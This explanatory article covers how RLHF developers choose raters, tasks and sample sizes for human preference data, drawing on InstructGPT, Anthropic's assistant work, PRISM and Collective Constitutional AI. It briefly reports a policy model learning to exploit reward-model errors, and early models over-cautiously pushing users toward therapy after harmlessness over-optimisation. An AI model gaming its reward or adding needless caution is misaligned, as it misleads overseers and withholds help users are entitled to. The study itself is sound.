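# Collecting human feedback for AI training: choosing raters, tasks and budget

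## What human feedback is used for and what its collectors must decide

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which developers use to change how the model behaves. The best-known way to use it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first tried on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to text. Papers call the people who give feedback annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, and "rater" covers them all.

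Language models need human feedback because they first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, and predicting text is a different job from doing what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives an example. The researchers asked GPT-3 to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more story assignments. That is a believable continuation of a page of writing exercises, but it is useless to the person who asked. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after training on human feedback, started telling the story.

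Developers can fix part of this by paying people to write good answers and training the model to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and there is rarely a single correct text for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. RLHF instead uses people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

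### From a comparison to a trained model

The process begins with a prompt, meaning a request or a conversation so far, and two or more candidate responses to it. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response was "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and included a warning that the information might be out of date. The rater chose the response naming Ramaphosa. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which the rater judged better.

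The pair doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other. This rater may have cared about the right name, the warning, or just the fuller sentence, and one pair isn't enough to tell which. The preferred response may also be incorrect. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that even when every response is wrong, the model can still learn from a well-judged choice among them.

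Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score r for a given response to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

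P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much. Over many similar pairs, these changes cancel out when raters choose the A-like response 73% of the time. So a gap of one point corresponds to a 73–27 split among raters, two points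 to 88–12, and zero to 50–50.

A score means nothing on its own, since adding 100 to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore have to choose the zero point, which the InstructGPT team set at the average score of the answers its raters had written. The formula also allows only one score per response. A 73–27 split produces the same gap in scores whether each rater was wavering or a firm minority of 27% disliked A, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

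In the last stage, which involves no raters, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write responses that score well. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts in this stage. A quirk in the raters' judgments therefore affects the scores of many responses they never read, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

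Developers hold it back with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

training reward = r(response) − β × ln(new probability of the response / starting probability)

The setting β controls the size of the penalty for making a response more probable than it was at the start of training. InstructGPT's β was 0.02. At that value, if training makes a response 22,000 times more probable, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2 points. On the reward model's scale, that is the gap between two responses that split raters 55–45. The penalty is therefore weak, which is one reason the quality of the response pairs matters.

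The cycle can repeat, with raters comparing responses from the newly trained model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described this loop for summaries of Reddit posts, and the InstructGPT team adopted the method.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for the best possible model under the penalised objective above, a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The method, DPO, puts the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. DPO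 uses the same pairs as reward-model training, so collectors face the same choices with either method.

### InstructGPT as a documented case

InstructGPT is an old model, but it remains a useful example because its data collection was described in more detail than companies usually give, and because the training worked. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

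OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive content and ranked model responses by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these answers out of 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this in place of selecting raters by demographics, which it could not legally do. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective. Of the 19 raters who later answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common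 nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

Raters wrote the prompts used to train the first version, because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some paired an instruction with worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT was running, its users supplied most of the prompts through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal details.

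The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from raters. Raters classified 45.6% of the customer prompts as requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming and 8.4% as chat. Only 4.2% asked for summarising and 3.5% for classifying, though both are common tasks in the public datasets the team used to tune two rival models. More than 96% of the data was in English.

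For each prompt, a rater saw between four and nine responses. The rater gave each one a quality score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. Ranking saves time because it compares many pairs at once: four responses contain six pairs, and nine contain 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

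The number of pairs overstates how much information the dataset contains, though. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A beats C, and all the pairs from one ranking share the same prompt, the same few responses and the same rater's mood. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, improving on its training data but getting worse on new data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss. For planning, the number of prompts is a safer measure of how much information such a dataset contains.

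Training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed 73% of the time on which of two summaries was better, a much narrower task that they had designed themselves. The unscreened group's higher agreement is only weak evidence against the screening test, because the test was meant to measure sensitivity to harmful content and the two groups may not have judged equally hard items.

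Quite different data could also produce an agreement rate of 72.6%. Every pair might be moderately hard, with each rater picking the more popular response 84% of the time. Or 45% of the pairs might be obvious to everybody, while raters choose at random on the other 55%. Both cases give an agreement rate within about half a point of 72.6%, well inside the margin of error. In the second case, more than half of the pairs would provide no information about which response is better, and a collector would want to find them and stop paying for them. Finding them takes several ratings of the same item, but OpenAI had most comparisons rated only once to save money.

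The team checked whether its reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. It split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. This small drop is good evidence that the raters shared a standard, but they had all passed the same test and read the same instructions, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

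OpenAI's raters were not the customers who wrote the prompts, and they could not see what the customer was working on or where the answer would end up. Half of the prompts in the reward-model set were no longer than 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, and raters marked about 8% of the set as ambiguous. Raters were told to infer what the user meant and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's reading and the user's intention could differ. Agreement rates cannot detect this, since two raters may make the same wrong guess. Raters had at first also judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because, without more context, it took too much speculation about how somebody would use the text.

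### What a collector has to decide

All of these figures reflect choices that OpenAI could have made differently. The choice that governs the rest is whose judgment the data should express. Ouyang and colleagues say they were training the model towards their raters' preferences and also towards their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, therefore interprets InstructGPT as a case of raters extending the designers' judgment, whereas other projects treat raters as a source of evidence or as people with a right to decide. Customers also influenced the data, but only through their requests, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts.

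Collectors must also choose their raters. OpenAI kept its team small so that researchers could talk to the raters constantly. This made the group less varied, and the researchers call it clearly unrepresentative of the people the model would affect. They generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, which protects the quality of the labels but leaves the hardest material out of the data.

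Choosing tasks means choosing both the prompts and the responses that raters compare. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of models fine-tuned only with supervised learning, with a smaller number from models already trained by RLHF. The reward model was therefore most accurate on text rather unlike what the final model would write.

The wording of the instructions to raters matters. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for InstructGPT, they had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they reversed this order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the final model. Smaller instructions may also affect a model's answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high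 speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging comes partly from telling raters to reward modesty about what one knows, although they did not test this.

Last, collectors must decide how much data to collect and how to spread it across prompts. If each of OpenAI's 33,207 prompts had one rater, the same number of rankings with three raters per prompt would have covered 11,069 prompts. OpenAI chose to cover more prompts and gave up most of its chance to see where its raters disagreed.

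Since then, many teams new to RLHF have replaced human ratings with AI feedback, meaning judgments made by another model. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Human work has meanwhile shifted towards specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on the data-work platform Prolific. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor has 30,000 contractors teaching their own jobs to AI models.

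## Deciding whose judgment the ratings should express

Coyne separates three roles that a rater's judgment can play. The choice among them matters most when a rater disagrees with the model's designers. In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. In the evidence role, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, or of public opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In the authority role, raters' judgments count because the raters represent the public. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if it doesn't persuade them.

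On Coyne's account, a single rater has no such authority. A group can acquire it if it is random or representative, and probably only if the designers also agree to be bound. The designers hire the raters and write the questions, which might undermine that authority. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies which then supervise them. This reply is fair, but it holds only if the designers don't interfere once the answers come in.

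### What each role requires

The raters' role affects whom a collector should recruit, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their answers. The table follows Coyne's recommendations. Gold labels here are the designers' own judgments, treated as correct.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels, agreement between raters | Majority label |
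| Evidence of facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Majority label |
| Evidence of public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by gold labels or agreement | Percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by gold labels or agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual default |

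The last column differs because disagreement between raters means different things. In the extension role, there is supposed to be one target, so disagreement is noise. For public opinion, the collector wants to measure the disagreement.

The case for using a majority label on factual questions comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if a common misconception means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding raters to a misinformed pool makes the majority label less accurate, so finding knowledgeable raters should come before finding more of them.

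Coyne rules out the usual checks for the last two rows without naming a replacement. One candidate is to test whether raters give consistent answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings aren't preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In the evidence role, that is a good reason to filter. In the authority role, filtering is harder to justify, because elections don't disqualify voters for inconsistency and removing these raters would often change the result. However, votes from people with no view on the matter provide little authority for a decision.

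### One answer judged in each role

Suppose a user asks a model whether their town should stop adding fluoride to its drinking water. The model answers yes, because fluoride damages children's brains, and urges the user to campaign against fluoridation. Of 100 raters asked whether this answer is harmful, 60 say it is.

When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the right pool is people whose earlier labels on health and politics matched the designers'. The instruction could be "Under our policy on health advice and political persuasion, is this answer harmful?" Raters who dislike the policy should apply it anyway. A 60–40 split suggests that the policy is unclear or that some raters misread it. The designers can review the answer themselves and side with the minority.

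A collector who wants evidence about facts should recruit toxicologists and dental researchers and ask them a narrower question: "Given what you know about fluoride at this concentration, is the health claim wrong in a way that could hurt someone?" A 60–40 split among them would be a sign that the science is unsettled or the question is badly worded. Their training gives them no special authority on whether a town should medicate its water supply, so the instruction has to leave that out.

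To measure public opinion, the collector would recruit a sample of the population the model serves and ask, "Would most people where you live consider this answer harmful?", or ask for their own views and count the responses. If 60% say the answer is harmful, a dataset that records only "harmful" loses most of that information.

The authority role also needs a random, representative sample, but the question becomes "Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer?" If majority rule is the agreed procedure, the designers have to follow the 60 who say no, even if they themselves think the answer is harmless. They can still record the views of the other 40. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) offers courts as a model, since a divided court issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissents.

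Coyne would give the two halves of this question to different people. On medication dosage, raters would provide evidence of the facts, while on political controversy they would have the authority to decide. He also gives raters authority over whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks that refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is the least convincing of his assignments, because it would let a majority vote for the model to withhold a plain fact. Coyne does limit raters to reasonable views of what "harmful" means, but a vote to refuse could still fall within that limit.

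### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, whose raters OpenAI screened partly for agreement with its researchers. This approach assumes that the designers share a single judgment, which may not be true. In the earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. A team that wants raters to copy its judgment should therefore probably resolve its own disagreements first.

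Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports. The team began with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It then picked out the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. It did this on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. The team banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter anyone by agreement. Later it hired freelancers on Upwork after similarly light vetting.

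When Bai and colleagues checked afterwards, their raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's soft cutoff was 75%, though on different items. If raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, 63% is a poor result, but a collector who wants the raters' own views has less reason to worry about it. Bai and colleagues also found that agreement was a poor measure of a rater's value in their setting, because raters who raised difficult topics tended to score lower on it. Neither company tried the other's policy on the same task, so we can't tell from these projects which policy trains the better reward model.

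Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, mostly because the team hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". This may overstate how much of a theory the team had. Bai and colleagues say they left the terms open because they were testing a training technique, and that they avoided the question of how deployed models should behave. They add that researchers alone shouldn't answer that question, and suggest that an independent organisation could build a preference dataset with wider input.

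### How designs work against themselves

The first failure Coyne describes is self-defeat, in which one part of a design undermines another, as when a collector wants community standards but removes raters for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne finds a mild case at Anthropic, where researchers discussed difficult cases with raters over Slack and so mixed their own judgment into the evidence. The written guidance, though sensible, went further by telling raters what the designers thought "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In a worked example about a user asking for flight prices, it called an invented fare a "terrible response" that raters should never reward. A later message suggested that raters probing for harmful behaviour treat factual inaccuracy as harmful.

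The second failure is fragmentation, in which vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. Some apply what they take to be company policy, others their own conscience or their guess at public opinion, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne's example is InstructGPT's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is a little unfair, because the full document, which OpenAI used for its final evaluations, defines each term. Ouyang and colleagues show that its definition of harm covers physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and important institutions. The document also gives rules for trade-offs and has raters decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

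A narrower version of the complaint is still valid. The document tells raters to penalise "bad real-world advice", but a rater looking at the fluoride answer wouldn't know whose idea of bad advice to use. Coyne suggests that such gaps partly explain low agreement between raters. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment that changes the stated role and measures the effect.

The third failure is misattribution, in which a project's public description contradicts itself or the project's design. For example, a company might select raters who agree with its staff, then say that the public decided what its model may say about fluoride. Coyne worries that the raters would then seem responsible for harm while the company kept control. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in 2022 by being open about their own influence and not claiming that their preferences were the right ones.

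### Whether designers and the public can both decide

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Authority requires raters to judge independently, and selecting them for agreement, training them on the designers' examples or overruling them suppresses that independence. This seems right for a single judgment. Suppose 60% of the public thinks a kind of answer is harmful and the designers side with the other 40%. If a screen removes half of the people who disagree with the designers, it leaves 30 who disagree and 40 who agree out of every 100 candidates. The designers' view now has a 57% majority in the pool, which looks like the result of a vote.

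The two roles may be able to share a project. Designers can decide which questions to put to the public and then accept the answers, much as a government sets an agency's remit. Coyne allows for this, saying that designers may choose the values and the method of aggregation and then stay at arm's length. A useful test of the public's authority is whether the designers would carry out a verdict they disliked. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI found broad agreement and adopted some changes where people disagreed with the document. Since the company chose which changes to adopt, the survey provided evidence of public opinion but did not give the public authority.

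*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to giving the public authority over a model's behavior. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges responses against a written list of principles, the constitution, but it lets the public supply the principles. A sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. A model then applied the resulting principles in training.

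*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but the actual rule was stricter. The researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. For example, a statement might be supported by 95% of the larger group, which has two thirds of the participants, and 40% of the smaller group. Overall support is then 77%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the cutoff of about 0.72. A fairly small minority can therefore block a statement. If the people who don't agree with it are spread evenly over both groups, about 15% of participants are enough, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.72. If they all belong to the smaller group in this example, about 9% are enough.

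The researchers still kept a good deal of control. They wrote 21 seed statements to start the voting and removed duplicates and unsuitable submissions, including "The AI should report illegal activity", which they rejected because the model had no means of doing so. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, and reworded the winning statements as instructions to a model. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

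The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) says this still hasn't been investigated. The public may therefore have decided what the text said without having much influence on how the model behaved.

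### Splitting the ratings by dimension

Coyne's main recommendation is to split the ratings into dimensions and choose the raters' role for each, instead of asking one pool for one overall judgment. For the fluoride answer, experts would check the health claim, a representative sample would decide whether the model may take sides, and the designers' own raters would judge the tone. The Collective Constitutional AI project already worked a little like this, because the public's principles governed harmlessness while the human ratings for helpfulness stayed the same.

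The hardest problem is that one training run must still combine the dimensions into a single reward, and whoever sets the weights can undo what the raters decided. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score plus λ times a harmlessness score. Answer A beats B by 1 point on helpfulness, but the public panel prefers B on harmlessness by 60–40, which is a gap of 0.4 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. With the same panel votes, A wins by 0.6 points if λ is 1, but B wins by 0.2 points if λ is 3.

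Equal weights also favor one pool over the other. Experts who split 88–12 produce a gap of 2 points, five times that of the divided public, so the more united pool dominates.

Anthropic ran into the merging problem when Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness ratings separately, then trained reward models on the mixture. Some early language models trained this way told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The team attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and partly fixed it by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. In doing so, the engineers decided how cautious the model should be. The weights may matter less in bigger models, at least for the reward model's accuracy. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten reduced the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the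 largest model's by only 1.5%.

Coyne has two replies. The first, which is persuasive, is that a single overall rating also weighs the dimensions against one another but hides how, so splitting it at least exposes the choice. The second is that the weights are themselves a question for extension, evidence or authority. This is true, but someone still has to decide which of the three should settle the weights. Designers can ask the public about weights. In a study on its alignment blog, OpenAI had participants rate six criteria for a response from −10 to 10, according to whether they wanted the model to meet or avoid each one and how much they cared. Participants could also add their own criteria. But somebody has to choose the six criteria and decide how to combine the ratings, so the designers keep the final say unless they hand over those choices too.

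## Recruiting raters who represent the people affected

A representative rater pool has the same mix of people as some population, while a diverse pool has many kinds of people in any proportions. If 10% of a country's adults are over 75, a pool of 300 with 30 people over 75 is representative by age. A pool with 150 people over 75 isn't representative, but it would be far better for finding out what people over 75 think. Collectors need a representative pool to say what share of the public prefers an answer, or to have raters decide on the public's behalf. A diverse pool is enough to discover which views exist.

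PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier example about South Africa's president, contains both kinds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They took 300 people each from the UK and the US, in proportions that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of raters. The full dataset is diverse, but it doesn't represent the world. The UK and the US have about 5% of the world's people but supply about two fifths of the raters. All the raters speak English, and the pool skews White, Western and educated.

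### From a population to a pool

The collector's first job is to define the population the raters should represent. For a model on sale in two countries, it could be the model's current users, all adults in both countries, or everyone affected by what the model writes, including people who avoid using it. The population of current users changes over time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 of the PRISM raters after two years and found that the share using a language model daily had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. A pool that matched daily users in 2023 would have been out of date by 2025.

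The collector then chooses between random sampling and quotas. In a random sample, such as one drawn from an address register, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. This is slow and expensive, and many of the people selected refuse to take part. With quotas, the collector decides how many people of each kind to include and accepts volunteers until each quota is full. Feedback projects usually do this with an online panel, because it is quick and cheap. The pool then matches the population on the characteristics in the quotas but may differ on anything else. For example, a 78-year-old who does paid tasks on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age.

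Adding characteristics to the quotas helps make the sample more representative. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. They also translated the material, because a survey in English would have excluded most Brazilians regardless of the quotas.

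Quotas are often hard to fill. Outside the UK and the US, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so PRISM needed many national studies. Even its UK and US samples were somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures, and PRISM could only partly correct this.

PRISM-X gives a reason not to use a language model to stand in for people missing from the rater pool. The researchers gave GPT-4o each rater's demographics, self-description and conversations with four models, then asked it to rank the models as the rater would. It picked the rater's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The raters' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated raters got the overall order of the models nearly right, so the method is weakest at predicting individuals. More advanced simulators may do better.

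Weighting corrects for a rater pool whose makeup doesn't match the population. Suppose people over 55 are 35% of the population but only 20% of the raters, and 30% of these older raters prefer answer A, compared with 60% of younger raters. Without weighting, A's share is 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 60% = 54%. Giving each older rater a weight of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 and each younger rater a weight of 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 0.81 lowers it to 49.5%, so A loses its majority. This works only if the older people who joined the pool think like those who didn't, and it can't help a group with no raters in the pool.

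Finally, the collector should store each rating with the prompt, all the responses the rater saw, and a code that links to the rater's profile. Giving some of the same items to raters from every group also helps. Otherwise, a difference between two groups' ratings may only reflect a difference between the items they received.

### How many people a sample needs

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is:

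margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of raters who prefer an answer and n is the number of raters. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 300 raters, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 300), or ±5.7 percentage points. If 55% of the pool prefers A, the true figure could be from 49% to 61%, so the collector can't be sure that a majority prefers A.

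Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. A group that makes up 10% of the population has 30 people in a pool of 300, which gives a margin of ±18 points. If 60% of them prefer A, the true share in that group could be from about 42% to 78%. Comparing these 30 people with the other 270 gives a margin of ±19 points on the difference, so only very large disagreements would be detectable. A sample of 300, which was Prolific's minimum for a census-matched pool when Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, is therefore large enough to establish a clear national majority but too small to measure minorities' preferences precisely.

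The collector needs 300 people from the small group to bring its margin down to ±5.7 points. Recruiting in proportion to the population would take 3,000 raters. A cheaper design is to recruit 300 from the small group and 300 from everyone else, then weight the small group back down to 10%. For most collectors, this is worth the loss of precision in the overall figure, which has a margin of ±5.1 points instead of the ±4.0 that 600 raters recruited in proportion would give.

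HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 language models, follows this design. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. They gave the groups roughly equal numbers of comparisons, then weighted the results to match census figures. But each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons across 378 possible pairs of models, an average of five to seven per pair. The rankings for single groups therefore depend heavily on the statistical model that pools information across groups.

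The formula depends on the number of raters, not the number of ratings. PRISM's 1,500 raters produced 68,371 scores, but additional scores from the same person mostly add information about that person. The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. If a panel attracts people with unusual tastes, recruiting ten times as many of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

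### How far groups predict preferences

Representative recruiting by age or ethnicity matters most for the ratings if these characteristics go along with different preferences. The evidence is mixed.

In PRISM, raters wrote their own prompts, and different groups asked about different topics. After the researchers controlled for the type of conversation they had asked raters to have, 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But most small clusters of similar prompts were as demographically mixed as a random sample.

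Groups of raters also ranked the 21 models in PRISM differently. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among African raters than overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower among Asian raters. Part of this regional difference may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from 100 randomly chosen raters were very noisy, with no stable order among the top ten.

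Their more convincing result came from simulations in which a random sample of raters picked one model for everybody. They then measured how well that model suited the rest. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a poor model, and samples of 100 American men served the US population worse than representative samples of 100. Samples of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the population as a whole slightly better than representative samples did, but left non-white people worse off. No model suited everyone. When the US sample's most popular model appeared alongside three randomly chosen models, people chose it only 45% of the time.

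Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries and found that nationality predicted very little about which values they preferred in responses. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, with four responses to each. For most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values, one took a balanced position and one was a model's default answer. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional against secular, and economic and physical security against self-expression. People within each country differed widely on both scales, but the countries barely differed. A collector who recruited in all five countries but recorded only each rater's country would miss most of the disagreement. The prompts were deliberately ordinary, so this may not hold for contentious topics.

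In HUMAINE, model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. This is a moderate effect for a ranking of 28 models, and ranks probably exaggerate it because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the finding that demographics matter.

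PRISM-X, which was not designed to compare groups, had some raters talk to a model that had received a short description of their age, gender, job and so on. They rated it 52 out of 100 on average, while a model trained on raters' individual past choices scored 65. Demographics were evidently a poor substitute for individual preferences. But much of the shortfall came from the first model's shorter answers, and larger models might make better use of the description.

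Two other studies point towards smaller group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 raters chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters on each. One action showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other showed its opposite. Raters in England and the US both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Age groups differed by at most six percentage points on empathy.

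These averages over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreement. If younger raters chose the empathetic action 70% of the time when a friend was involved and 30% when a colleague was, and older raters did the reverse, both groups would average 50%. The study is good evidence that no large group in its pool was generally more empathetic or assertive than another. It is weaker evidence on whether groups would disagree over a given response. Most of the raters were also American or British.

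*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) used 219,359 ratings from five datasets to test whether a rater's gender and ethnicity affected how often two language models gave a text the same label as the rater. Gender, ethnicity and the dataset together explained almost none of the variation in agreement (the fit was 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The fit rose to 0.213 when the researchers added the label itself, how difficult the text was, how easily the rater took offence and how closely the rater agreed with others of the same group. So some apparent group effects arise because one group happened to receive harder texts or included a few unusually sensitive raters.

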